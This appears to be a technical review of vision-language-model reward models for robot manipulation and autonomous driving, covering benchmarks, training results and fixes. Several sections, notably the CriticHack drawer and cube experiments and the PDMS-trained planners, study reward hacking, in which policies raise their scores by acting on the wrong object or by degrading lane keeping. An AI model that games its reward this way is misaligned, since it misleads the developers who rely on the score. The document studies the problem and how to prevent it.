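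Reversed frames are a poorer substitute for real setbacks because real setbacks run forwards in time. A model can learn to spot backward motion without learning what an accident looks like. Robometer was trained on rewound videos, yet its score rose in 74% of the steps in which the task state got worse. It did better when something already achieved was undone, perhaps because an emptied shelf looks somewhat like the start of the task, as it does in a rewound video.

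Qin and colleagues instead used real mistakes in their method, ReTVL. People who operate a robot to record demonstrations often fumble and try again, and developers usually ignore or discard these moments. For ReTVL, an annotator marks only the moment when each correction begins. If the robot sets a block down crookedly and then lifts it to try again, the researchers assume that the value was higher before the mistake, lowest around the start of the correction, and higher again afterwards. They use these assumptions to form pairs of moments and train the model to score the better moment in each pair higher, using a Bradley-Terry-style loss. Pairs that reach further from the marked moment count for less because the mark is weaker evidence about them. Away from retries, the model still learns from ordinary time-based labels.

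The researchers tested the scores on 20 new recordings of each of four real-robot tasks. Besides VOC, they measured how often a model scored the moments before a mistake, and those after the recovery, above the retry itself. The clock's results follow from the definitions:

| Model | VOC | Before scored above retry | After scored above retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 0.086 | 0.828 |
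| TOPReward | 0.903 | 0.329 | 0.917 |
| RECAP-Value | 0.985 | 0.296 | 0.854 |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 0.740 | 0.967 |

Robometer's results are close to what elapsed time alone would give. RECAP-Value is the fairest comparison for ReTVL because the researchers trained it from the same starting model, with labels based on the number of steps left until success. ReTVL scored the moments before a mistake higher than the retry far more often than RECAP-Value did, though their VOC was almost the same.

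The form of the labels also mattered. When the researchers lowered the time-based labels around each retry instead of using pairs, VOC rose slightly to 0.994, but the share of cases in which the moments before a mistake scored higher fell from 0.740 to 0.486. Choosing between the two versions by VOC would therefore have meant choosing the worse one.

Better scores also made the data more useful. The researchers trained robot policies to imitate recordings of mixed quality, giving more weight to segments in which the score rose. Over 80 trials, the policies succeeded 41% of the time with equal weights, 63% with RECAP-Value's weights and 80% with ReTVL's. The scores only weighted existing recordings, so the policies could not search for errors in the scores.

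ReTVL assumes that a retry improves the situation, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that some corrections fail. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) test this case in *RoboValue*. Human operators made a deliberate mistake, then ignored it, corrected it, or tried to correct it and failed. The score should recover only if the correction worked. In one example, the score rebounded after a failed correction, and in another it rose while a video played backwards. Even models that otherwise estimated progress well struggled to recognise effective recoveries. The benchmark covers 35 tasks, 20 of them on real robots. Because the failures are deliberate, they may be tidier than those of a learned policy.

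Errors like these also affect evaluations of robot policies. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* turns progress scores into measures of how a policy behaves, such as the share of its largest setback that it recovers. In the book example, the robot recovered none of its setback, but a judge whose scores rise with elapsed time would show no setback. The toolkit's default judge is a Robo-Dopamine model, and on RRM-Bench-1K at most 22% of the drops in progress that models of this family reported were real. A policy's measured "recovery" may therefore often follow a setback that never happened.

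## What happens when a policy is trained on the score

Robots have learned real tasks from VLM scores. In trials with two fine-tuned reward models, RoboReward and Robometer, policies that had succeeded at most 20% of the time came to succeed at least half the time. A later experiment, CriticHack, found that the same kind of training can also teach a robot to act on the wrong object, and that developers' usual checks do not reveal this.

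### Learning on real robots

Lee and colleagues used the larger RoboReward model to train a WidowX robot arm on two tasks it had not seen in training. They started from a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into a movement, and used a method called DSRL to learn which noise leads to better movements. Each attempt earned a single reward at its end. For comparison, they repeated the training with a person's verdict of success or failure as the reward, and with grades from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the model that had given full marks to a toy monkey hovering above its towel. They then ran each policy 20 times:

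| Source of reward | Move monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

On the monkey task, training on RoboReward's scores produced about two thirds of the improvement that training on a person's verdicts did. On the drawer task, it produced almost nine tenths. Gemini's grades barely helped on the monkey task, raising successes from one in 20 to two in 20.

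In simulation, the same researchers found that policies trained with more accurate reward models performed better. They took versions of one reward model from different stages of its training and ran reinforcement learning with each on three tasks. The correlation between the versions' accuracy on held-out attempts and the policies' performance was 0.83. This supports using held-out accuracy to choose between versions of one model, which is easier than choosing between models that make different kinds of errors.

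Liang and colleagues gave their reward model, Robometer, a larger role. In their trials, it scored every step and also determined when the robot had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene. At each step, the robot lost 1 point and gained Robometer's progress score, between 0 and 1. The attempt ended when Robometer's estimated probability of success passed 0.6.

The robot had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. With rewards from Robometer, its success rate rose from 20% to 85% in about 40 minutes of robot time. With rewards from the smaller RoboReward model, it reached 55%. In a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

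RoboReward's false positives explain much of the difference. During training on the bowl task, RoboReward reported 51 successes, 45 of them false, while Robometer reported 18, all real. RoboReward often gave its top grade when the robot was handling another object, which ended the attempt and rewarded the wrong action. In the corn task, it often gave the top grade when the corn landed near the pot, so the system moved on to the lid. The resulting policy often dropped corn into various parts of the dish rack.

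The setup disadvantaged RoboReward, which its developers built to grade finished attempts. Here it graded the same attempt repeatedly as the robot moved, and each query added another chance of ending the attempt by mistake. RoboReward had worked well in Lee and colleagues' trials, where it graded each attempt once.

Liang and colleagues also used Robometer to score fixed recordings of good and bad attempts on a different robot. Policies trained on these scores succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative reward. As in the ReTVL experiment, the policies learned only from recordings, so this is a less demanding test of a reward than trial-and-error learning.

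### The drawer experiment

Wan and colleagues' survey lists three ways to validate a model that judges robots: comparing its judgments with human labels, measuring how well the policy it trains performs, and looking for behaviour that earns a high score without doing the task. The trials with RoboReward and Robometer mainly used the second, but a success rate doesn't show what the robot does in failed attempts.

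In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation on scores from fixed reward models. They classified what the robot did using the simulator's own records, which the reward models never received.

In the main task, the robot is instructed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the robot opens the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. In most other failures, the robot makes little progress on anything.

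The starting policy had learned only from demonstrations. In each training run, it made 5,040 attempts, and the researchers updated it with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Robometer received eight frames of each attempt and estimated the probability of success at the last frame, and this estimate was the reward. The control runs differed only in the reward, which was how far the middle drawer had opened according to the simulator.

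The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and made wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Training changed these rates as follows, in percentage points:

| Reward | Training runs | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's record of the drawer | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer with step costs and early ending | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
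| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |

Training with Robometer raised the success rate from 17% to 27%, but it also raised wrong-object failures from 14% to 25%, which a developer watching only the success rate would have missed. Three further runs with each of the first two rewards gave similar results. Across all eight runs per reward, wrong-object failures rose by at least 7.4 points in every Robometer run and by no more than 4.1 points in any control run, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Because the task, the algorithm and the starting policy were the same, the difference must come from the reward.

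The third row of the table follows the reward used in Robometer's real-robot trials. In a related set of drawer attempts, Robometer with a threshold of 0.6 accepted 89% of the wrong-object failures but only 73% of the successes. It also accepted the failures earlier, on average at step 236 of 300 compared with step 295 for the successes, so the failures incurred fewer per-step penalties. The same threshold had produced no false positives in the bowl trial. Robometer may have done so much worse on the drawers because they look alike and differ mainly in position, whereas a bowl looks different from most things on a table.

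Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment from a "warm start", using a policy for a different drawer layout that had already been partly trained on RoboReward's and Robometer's scores. The success rate rose by 8.4 percentage points and the rate of wrong-object failures by 3.8. They also compared each test attempt before and after training, for a total of 2,560 pairs. Other kinds of failure became successes in 302 pairs and wrong-object failures in 189, while successes became wrong-object failures in only 45. Training mostly replaced attempts that achieved nothing with either the right action or the wrong one.

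The effect carried over to a real robot. The researchers built a matching cabinet and ran the simulation-trained policies on a Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials for each kind of policy:

| Policy | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |

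The two trained policies' wrong-object failures differ by 14.2 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 points. The size of the effect on hardware is therefore uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear.

### Why accuracy and success both look good

Before training on a reward model, a developer would normally check that it separates successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was 0.850, which looks respectable.

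That figure mixes two very different comparisons. Against wrong-object failures alone, the AUROC was 0.539, barely better than guessing. Against all other failures, it was 0.914. The overall value is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures, or 17%:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76, because the many attempts in which the robot achieved nothing are easy to recognise. The overall AUROC can therefore hide scoring errors on the few wrong-object failures, which are the ones that matter.

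To find out why Robometer scored the wrong drawer so highly, Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 attempts with different instructions. With the correct instruction, attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.68 and those that opened the top drawer averaged 0.62. When they changed the instruction to "open the top drawer", the averages were 0.75 and 0.60, so the middle drawer still scored higher even though it was now the wrong one. With "pick up the cup", both averages fell below 0.02. Robometer's score evidently depends on the kind of task but hardly at all on which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward also scored the middle drawer higher when the instruction named the top one.

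Robometer's training probably contributed to this, because its mismatched videos and instructions usually differ in much more than the position of one object. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

The other usual check is whether the success rate rises during training, and it does. Both outcomes grow together because of how training changes the mix of outcomes.

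### How training reweights outcomes

Developers often limit how far training can move a policy from its starting point. One way is to subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new distribution of rollouts differs from the old one. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the reward of a rollout, π₀ is the starting policy, and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose rollouts fall into a few types. The starting policy produces type i with probability qᵢ, the trained policy produces it with probability pᵢ, and each rollout of that type earns rᵢ. The objective becomes

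Σ pᵢrᵢ − β Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one type to another gains nothing. The derivative with respect to pᵢ, which is rᵢ − β ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) − β, must therefore be the same for every type. It follows that ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) equals rᵢ / β plus a constant, and so

pᵢ = qᵢ exp(rᵢ / β) / Z

where Z is the sum of qⱼ exp(rⱼ / β) over all types and makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the best policy keeps the starting mix of rollouts but multiplies each type by the exponential of its reward. The quantity 1/β is the strength of the optimisation. At strength 0 nothing changes, and at high strength the best-scoring types crowd out the rest.

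In the drawer experiment, the starting shares were 17.2% successes, 14.1% wrong-object failures and 68.7% other failures. Robometer's average scores were 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-object failures. The overall average was 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. At strength 2, the weights are:

- successes: 0.172 × exp(1.28) = 0.619
- wrong-object failures: 0.141 × exp(1.22) = 0.478
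- other failures: 0.687 × exp(0.36) = 0.985

They add up to 2.08, so successes make up 30% of the new mix and wrong-object failures 23%. The same calculation at other strengths gives:

| Strength (1/β) | Successes | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 2 | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| 5 | 47% | 34% | 19% |
| 10 | 61% | 37% | 2% |

As the strength increases, an outcome becomes more common as long as its reward is above the current average. Wrong-object failures score slightly below successes but far above the initial average of 0.32, so they become more common at first. They start to decline slowly only near strength 9, when almost all the other failures have gone and the average has reached their score of 0.61.

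The effect of training therefore depends on the starting policy as well as the reward model. Suppose a better policy started with 80% successes, 15% wrong-object failures and 5% other failures, and Robometer's scores stayed the same. The average score would be 0.6125, just above the wrong-object score, so training would make wrong-object failures very slightly less common.

Giving every rollout in a class the same reward is a simplification. Real scores vary within each class, and the exponential gives the highest ones the most weight, so at high strength the top of each class's range matters more than its average. Luo and colleagues instead reweighted the 512 individual rollouts, choosing the strength that reproduced the rise in reward seen in training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in successes and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, compared with average increases of 10.0 and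 10.2 over eight training runs. Some mismatch is expected because PPO does not solve this exact problem and training can create new behaviour, whereas reweighting only changes how often existing behaviour occurs.

Strong optimisation reduces success if wrong-object failures get the highest scores. Luo and colleagues saw this in a restricted version of the drawer task, where the warm-start policy stayed frozen and training only chose which of 24 fixed noise sequences to feed it. In one run trained on Robometer's score, successes fell from 12 to 4 in 64 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. The same training on the simulator's record gave 54 successes and one wrong-object failure. A developer would notice such a collapse, but the problem is harder to notice with moderate training on a slightly better score, because the success rate keeps improving.

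### Predictions made before training

An explanation found after the fact may fit only the case that suggested it, so Luo and colleagues used the rule to make predictions about another task. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. In a wrong-object failure, the robot stacked the decoy instead.

The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, because its demonstrations stacked each cube half the time. Stacking the wrong cube mainly replaces stacking the right one, whereas opening the wrong drawer can replace almost any other attempt. For the cubes, the relevant comparison is therefore between the scores of right and wrong stacks, not with the average over all attempts.

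Robometer turned out to prefer stacks made from one of the two positions. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, this preference outweighed the difference between the cubes. The researchers wrote down a prediction for each of three arrangements before training on it:

| Arrangement | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Near-red decoy in the preferred position | Increase | 20% → 69% |
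| Near-red decoy in the other position | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Decoy in the preferred position, sometimes near-red and sometimes blue | No increase | 18% → 0% |

In the first arrangement, Robometer's average score was 0.67 for wrong stacks and 0.55 for correct ones. Training on the simulator's record of success eliminated wrong stacks in that arrangement. Just swapping the two cubes turned Robometer from a harmful reward into a good one. In the arrangements without an increase, training on its score raised success to 88% and 84%.

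The third arrangement was the hardest to predict. Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube, so the target's position scored higher when the decoy was blue. When the decoy was near-red, the other position scored higher. The policy chose one position for both colours, and the target's position had the higher average score. A calculation that treated each colour separately would have wrongly predicted that the near-red decoy would still lead the policy to the wrong position.

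These results also show the limits of a single accuracy figure. The reward model was the same in all three arrangements, and whether it did harm depended on where the cubes stood and how the policy chose between them. In the restricted drawer and stacking experiments, Luo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures over 26 settings. Across the drawer settings that used Robometer, the measured change in these failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between the wrong-object score and the average score, but only 0.10 with the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures.

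### A four-step check

The rule needs only attempts by the starting policy, so a developer can apply it before any training:

1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

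Step 4 requires some judgment about what replaces what. The comparison is with all attempts in the drawer task and with correct stacks in the stacking task.

Luo and colleagues applied the check in nine studies, and it correctly predicted all five increases and all four cases with no increase. They made seven of the nine predictions before training. The studies cover only two tasks and two reward models, so the nine results are not fully independent, but few other tests of a reward model have a comparable record of predicting the effects of training.

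The check also took only 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A program can label the attempts in simulation, and a person can label a few hundred on a real robot by watching the videos. When the researchers scored videos of their starting policy on the Franka arm, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all attempts, so the check would have given the right warning on real images too.

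Its main limitation is that a developer has to know which failure to look for. The starting policy also has to produce that failure often enough for the developer to estimate its score. The initial attempts won't include a trick that the policy learns halfway through training, so developers still need to measure outcomes during training by some means other than the reward.

### Putting the other objects back

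If the check gives a warning, training more gently does not solve the problem. In the warm-start runs, wrong-object failures rose at every stage as the policy moved away from its starting point, so stopping early reduces both these failures and successes. Comparing two instructions doesn't work either. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" ranked wrong-object failures above successes, because Robometer's scores favored the middle drawer even more strongly when the instruction named the top one.

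The repair that worked changes the frames Robometer scores. After each attempt, a program restores the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, returns every object the instruction does not name to its initial position, and renders the frame again. Robometer then scores the new frames as usual. If the robot wrongly pulled the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its initial position, so the action earns no credit.

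On the starting policy's attempts, this reduced the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, and left the average score of successes at 0.61. Training on the new scores increased successes by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost exactly the same changes as training on the simulator's record. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, wrong stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, the rate of wrong-object failures was 10.8%, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained on the ordinary score.

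Two controls show that the fix depends on returning the objects. Rendering the frames again without moving anything did not fix the problem. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved by more than 1 mm, cut successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successful attempts had also nudged another drawer.

Re-rendering needs no labels, but it needs the simulator's record of every object's position and a way to tell which objects the instruction names. That is much of the information a perception-based rule would use, and in the drawer task a rule using the same information trained equally good policies. Re-rendering is more useful where a simulator is available but success is hard to write as a rule. It can't help a robot learning on a real table unless another system can reconstruct and redraw the scene.

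Luo and colleagues also trained a small classifier on 384 attempts the simulator labelled as successes or failures. Multiplying Robometer's score by the classifier's probability of success removed the increase in wrong-object failures from the warm start. The classifier worked just as well on its own, so Robometer's score added no measurable benefit.

### Other failures that score too well

Opening the wrong drawer is one of many failures that look like progress. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that current robot reward models systematically over-reward behaviour that people would reject, because the models' training data contains too little bad behaviour.

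The three models tested were GVL running on GPT-5, a Robo-Dopamine model, and ReWiND, a smaller model trained partly on artificially altered successes. The videos and their human scores came from RoboArena. For every pair of attempts at the same task with different scores, the test was whether the model's total reward put them in the same order. Guessing would be right half the time. The models were right in 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, in the low to mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects, and in 52% to 62% for using tools.

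A wrong order could mean that a model scores failures too high or that it scores successes too low. The researchers' examples show more directly that models score failures too high. In one video, a two-armed robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards. In another, a robot pouring nuts onto a plate spilled some beside it, and the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

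Tian and colleagues did not train policies on these scores, but the reweighting rule suggests that if a policy mostly fails to pour at all, training will make careless pours more common along with good ones, because a careless pour scores far above the average. The success rate could rise even as careless pours become more common.

Re-rendering would not fix this. The instruction names the nuts, so the new picture still shows them where they fell. Re-rendering could even make matters worse by hiding collisions. If the robot knocks over a vase that the instruction doesn't mention, the program draws the vase upright in the picture it gives the reward model, so the accident doesn't affect the score.

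As a remedy, Tian and colleagues propose collecting and sharing more recordings of failures. As a first test, they added examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of common mistakes hardly helped. Adding images of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a reward for each moment of the failed attempt improved it by about 10% on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the tasks being tested, so the result shows what a developer could gain by recording a robot's failures at a known task. It is weaker evidence about tasks with no recorded failures.

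A camera can't measure force or grip, which Robometer's developers list among the limits of their model. Tian and colleagues also consider the objection that this missing information is the real problem, and reply that people judge the same behaviour correctly without such measurements. Their reply is convincing for the spilled nuts and the struck bowl, which are visible, but a grip that is about to slip may look secure to a person too.

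## Driving: the VLM score tested against the rule-based score

Public driving datasets include the bounding boxes and maps that rules need, so researchers can score the same path with rules and with a VLM, and train the same planner on either score. DriveReward reports the most direct comparison, in which training on the VLM's score gave about three quarters of the improvement that training on the rule-based score did. Adding two of the VLM's judgments to the rules worked slightly better than the rules alone.

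### The Predictive Driver Model Score

The usual rule-based score is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), which *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced along with a benchmark of recorded traffic scenes. A planner receives the sensor data at one moment and outputs a path for the next four seconds. A simulated controller then drives a simple model of the car along that path, while everyone else moves as they did in the recording. Rules compute five subscores from the annotated map and the boxes around other road users:

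- No at-fault collisions (NC): 0 if the car is at fault for hitting a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and otherwise 1.
- Drivable area compliance (DAC): 0 if the car leaves the road, and otherwise 1.
- Ego progress (EP): the distance covered along the centre of the route, as a fraction of what a rule-based planner could safely cover.
- Time to collision (TTC): 0 if the car would at any moment hit something soon by keeping its speed and heading, and otherwise 1.
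- Comfort (C): 1 if acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within fixed limits.

The first two multiply a weighted average of the other three:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

A safe, smooth path that covers 80% of the possible distance scores 1 × 1 × (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.92. A second path covers the full distance but cuts a corner across the pavement. Its weighted average is 1, but leaving the road makes its DAC 0, so its score is 0 regardless of progress.

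Human drivers average a PDMS of 0.948 on the benchmark's standard test set, and a car that holds a constant speed and heading averages 0.206. In tests with 151 planners, PDMS also predicted performance in longer simulations better than an older measure based on distance from the human driver's path.

### Safe driving in the wrong direction

DriveReward (Chen et al.) points out that PDMS hardly penalises a missed exit. In its example, a car should bear right into a side road but drives safely straight on. The car loses only a little progress, which NAVSIM measures along the intended route. If the side road leaves at 20° and the whole path lies beyond the fork, the car still covers about 94% of the distance in the side road's direction (cos 20° = 0.94). In the example above, EP would fall from 0.8 to 0.75 and PDMS from 0.92 to 0.90.

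PDMS also doesn't account for traffic lights and stop signs, as *NAVSIM* acknowledges, or for driving on the correct side of the road. To measure the effect of this last omission, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, shifted paths sideways so that the car drove against the direction of its lane. They kept 42 pairs in which both the original and shifted paths avoided collisions and stayed on the road. The shifted paths ran against the lane direction for 8.8 m on average, but the mean difference in PDMS was only 0.00002.

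Such gaps matter because developers now train planners on PDMS. After the planner ReCogDrive-2B was trained this way, its PDMS rose from 0.863 to 0.905, but its lane-keeping score fell from 0.860 to 0.802 and its planned heading wobbled more than three times as much. However, another planner, NoRD, started from a much lower PDMS and improved on nearly everything that Zhu and colleagues measured.

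Some of the gains also depended on how the simulator carried out the plans. Zhu and colleagues ran closed-loop tests, in which the planner makes a new plan every half second and its driving determines what it sees next. Training raised ReCogDrive-2B's score from 0.580 to 0.798 when a simulated controller followed its plans, but lowered it from 0.688 to 0.452 when the simulator moved the car exactly as planned. The controller may have smoothed out erratic movements that the planner had learned, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

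A VLM that reproduced PDMS perfectly would therefore reproduce these problems too. Researchers need a different standard to show that a VLM judges driving better than the rules do.

### Comparisons with human judgment

The benchmark's second version uses an extended score, EPDMS. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives the formula:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TL × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·C + 2·EC) / 16

The new multipliers cover driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TL), and the new terms in the average cover lane keeping (LK) and another comfort measure (EC). None of them measures whether the car took its exit. *PriorEye* (2026) describes another change, which gives the planner full marks on any rule where the human driver in the recording scored 0.

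EPDMS, the longer list of rules, can still misjudge sensible driving. A car fails lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the lane's centre for over two seconds, even if the driver is making room for a stopped van. In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of paths from scenes where EPDMS often makes this kind of mistake. Each pair contained the human driver's path and an alternative, and the paper's main author chose the better one. On 1,166 test pairs, EPDMS picked the same path 41.4% of the time, GPT-5 55.2%, and the DriveCritic model, a fine-tuned VLM with 7 billion parameters, 76.0%.

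The 41.4% is little evidence of how EPDMS would do in ordinary driving. In 503 of the pairs, the paths differed only in progress, so EPDMS had to prefer the faster one, but the annotator preferred the slower human path in 304 of them. The comparison also seems to leave out the exemption for human violations, which would cancel the lane-keeping penalty in many other pairs. The annotator chose the human driver's path in 78% of the pairs, so a judge that always recognised and chose that path would agree with the annotator more often than DriveCritic does. Only one person labelled the test, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed.

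Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, used a larger set of human labels. They searched recordings of human driving for moments that scored badly under the rules, and asked annotators whether the driving was reasonable in context. The test set has 1,083 two-second clips, of which 23.3% show unreasonable driving. The table gives the AUROC for telling the two kinds of clip apart, where 0.5 is guessing:

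| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.577 |
| GPT-5.4, zero-shot | 0.486 |
| Gemini 3.1, zero-shot | 0.566 |
| Fine-tuned VLM that gives the score itself | 0.687 |
| Fine-tuned VLM that selects rules (DriveJudge-2B) | 0.780 |
| Fine-tuned VLM that selects rules (DriveJudge-8B) | 0.789 |

The rules and both frontier models did little or no better than guessing. GPT-5.4 looks better on plain accuracy, at 76.7%, but calling every clip reasonable would give the same accuracy. EPDMS is again at a disadvantage because its low scores determined which clips entered the dataset. The frontier models did not have this disadvantage, but newer models perceive scenes much more reliably and might do better.

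DriveJudge's VLM decides which of seven rules apply in the scene, and code then computes a weighted average of the scores for only those rules. Suppose a car leaves its lane to pass a stopped van and scores 0.8 for progress, 0 for lane keeping, and 1 for both time to collision and comfort. With respective weights of 5, 2, 5 and 2, the average is 11/14, or 0.79. If the VLM drops lane keeping, the average rises to 11/12, or 0.92. In one example from the paper, a car moves into the opposite lane to avoid roadworks, which EPDMS penalises heavily but DriveJudge gives the full score.

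Comparing the two fine-tuned VLMs, one with rules and one without, provides the best evidence that the approaches complement each other. Selecting rules raised the AUROC from 0.687 to 0.780, so the geometric calculations supplied something that the VLM's own score missed. The VLM also mattered, since a fine-tuned model without a VLM reached only 0.551 when it selected the rules.

Neither DriveJudge nor DriveCritic is perception-free, because both VLMs receive an overhead map showing lanes and other vehicles along with the camera images. DriveCritic also receives the scores for progress and lane keeping. Sun and colleagues did not test DriveJudge in closed-loop driving or train a planner on its score.

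### How accurate DriveReward is

DriveReward, the paper behind the phrase "perception-free reward model", removes the map and boxes at the time of scoring. Its model has one billion parameters and starts from InternVL3, an open VLM. For each candidate path, it predicts the five PDMS subscores along with two new ones:

- Command following is 1 if the path ends close enough, measured sideways, to where the human driver's path ended, and otherwise 0. This penalises the missed exit.
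- Legality is 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line, and otherwise 1.

Recorded driving contains few mistakes, so Chen and colleagues paired each scene with several paths. Some came from the human driver, some from other recordings with a similar speed and acceleration, and some from planners. A path that was safe in its original scene may hit a car or leave the road in another, which gives the model failures to learn from.

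They then tested the model on 5,000 examples from NAVSIM's test set. These are the percentages of correct judgments:

| Model | Collisions | Staying on the road | Command following | Legality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 29.6 | 61.4 | 67.2 | 67.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 64.2 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.8 | 62.4 | 71.4 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 30.3 | 59.3 | 74.4 | 80.6 |
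| Qwen3.5-4B | 59.9 | 61.5 | 80.1 | 78.8 |
| InternVL3-1B, fine-tuned | 72.2 | 75.6 | 95.5 | 92.2 |
| DriveReward-1B | 80.6 | 81.2 | 99.9 | 97.6 |

Fine-tuning clearly matters more here than size, at least among small models. According to the abstract, proprietary models also fell short, but the results include no frontier model. The closest substitute is the zero-shot results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 on DriveJudge's clips, but they come from a different task.

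DriveReward was considerably more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning before the scores. Without that reasoning, accuracy fell to 71.3% on collisions and 73.6% on staying on the road. A training step that aligned the model's features with those of a geometry network added only 1.5 and 0.4 points, respectively.

The high figures in the last two columns are less impressive than they look. The model receives both the path and the command as text, so it may often be able to check whether the path follows the command without using the image. Illegal paths are rare in the training data, and if they are equally rare in the test data, a model could get most legality judgments right by always answering "legal".

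The collision and road judgments are harder, and they also matter more because both are multipliers in PDMS. If errors in the two were independent, DriveReward would get both right in about 65% of cases (0.806 × 0.812). In the other cases, a mistake could change a score from 0.9 to 0 or from 0 to 0.9.

### Training a planner on either score

Chen and colleagues still improved planners by training them on these predictions. They first trained the planners to imitate human driving, then applied reinforcement learning with either the VLM's predicted PDMS or the rule-based PDMS as the reward. On NAVSIM, a 2-billion-parameter planner's PDMS (out of 100) rose from 80.8 to 82.2 with the VLM's score and to 83.3 with the rule-based score. An 8-billion-parameter planner's rose from 85.6 to 86.8 and 87.9, respectively. The VLM's score thus gave about half the gain of the rule-based score, on a test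 that favours the latter because it evaluates planners with that same score.

Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 routes in the CARLA driving simulator, is a fairer test. Its driving score combines how much of the route the car completes with penalties for violations. According to *DriveDPO* (2025), a route counts as a success only if the car arrives in time without breaking any traffic rules. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter planner with three different rewards:

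| Reward | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| PDMS predicted by the VLM | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Rule-based PDMS | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Rule-based PDMS with the VLM's command and legality scores | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

Training with the VLM's score raised the driving score by 11.2 points, compared with 14.8 for the rule-based score. This is a strong result for a model that misjudged about one in five collisions and had learned to score paths only on real street scenes, not CARLA's computer graphics. Training can tolerate many random errors in the reward because the planner learns from the average over many attempts.

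For the combined reward, the researchers added the VLM's two extra scores to the weighted average:

NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C + 2·CF + 2·LG) / 16

CF is command following and LG is legality. In the earlier example, the path that takes the exit now scores 0.94 and the path that misses it scores 0.80. The difference grows from 0.02 to 0.14, so the score rewards the planner much more for following the route.

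The combined reward did best, but it beat the rules alone by only 2.1 points in driving score and roughly five successful routes out of 220. With a single result for each reward, a difference this small could be due to chance. On NAVSIM, adding the two scores raised PDMS by 0.5 and 0.6 points for two planners and did not change it for a third. All three planners became slightly safer and made slightly less progress.

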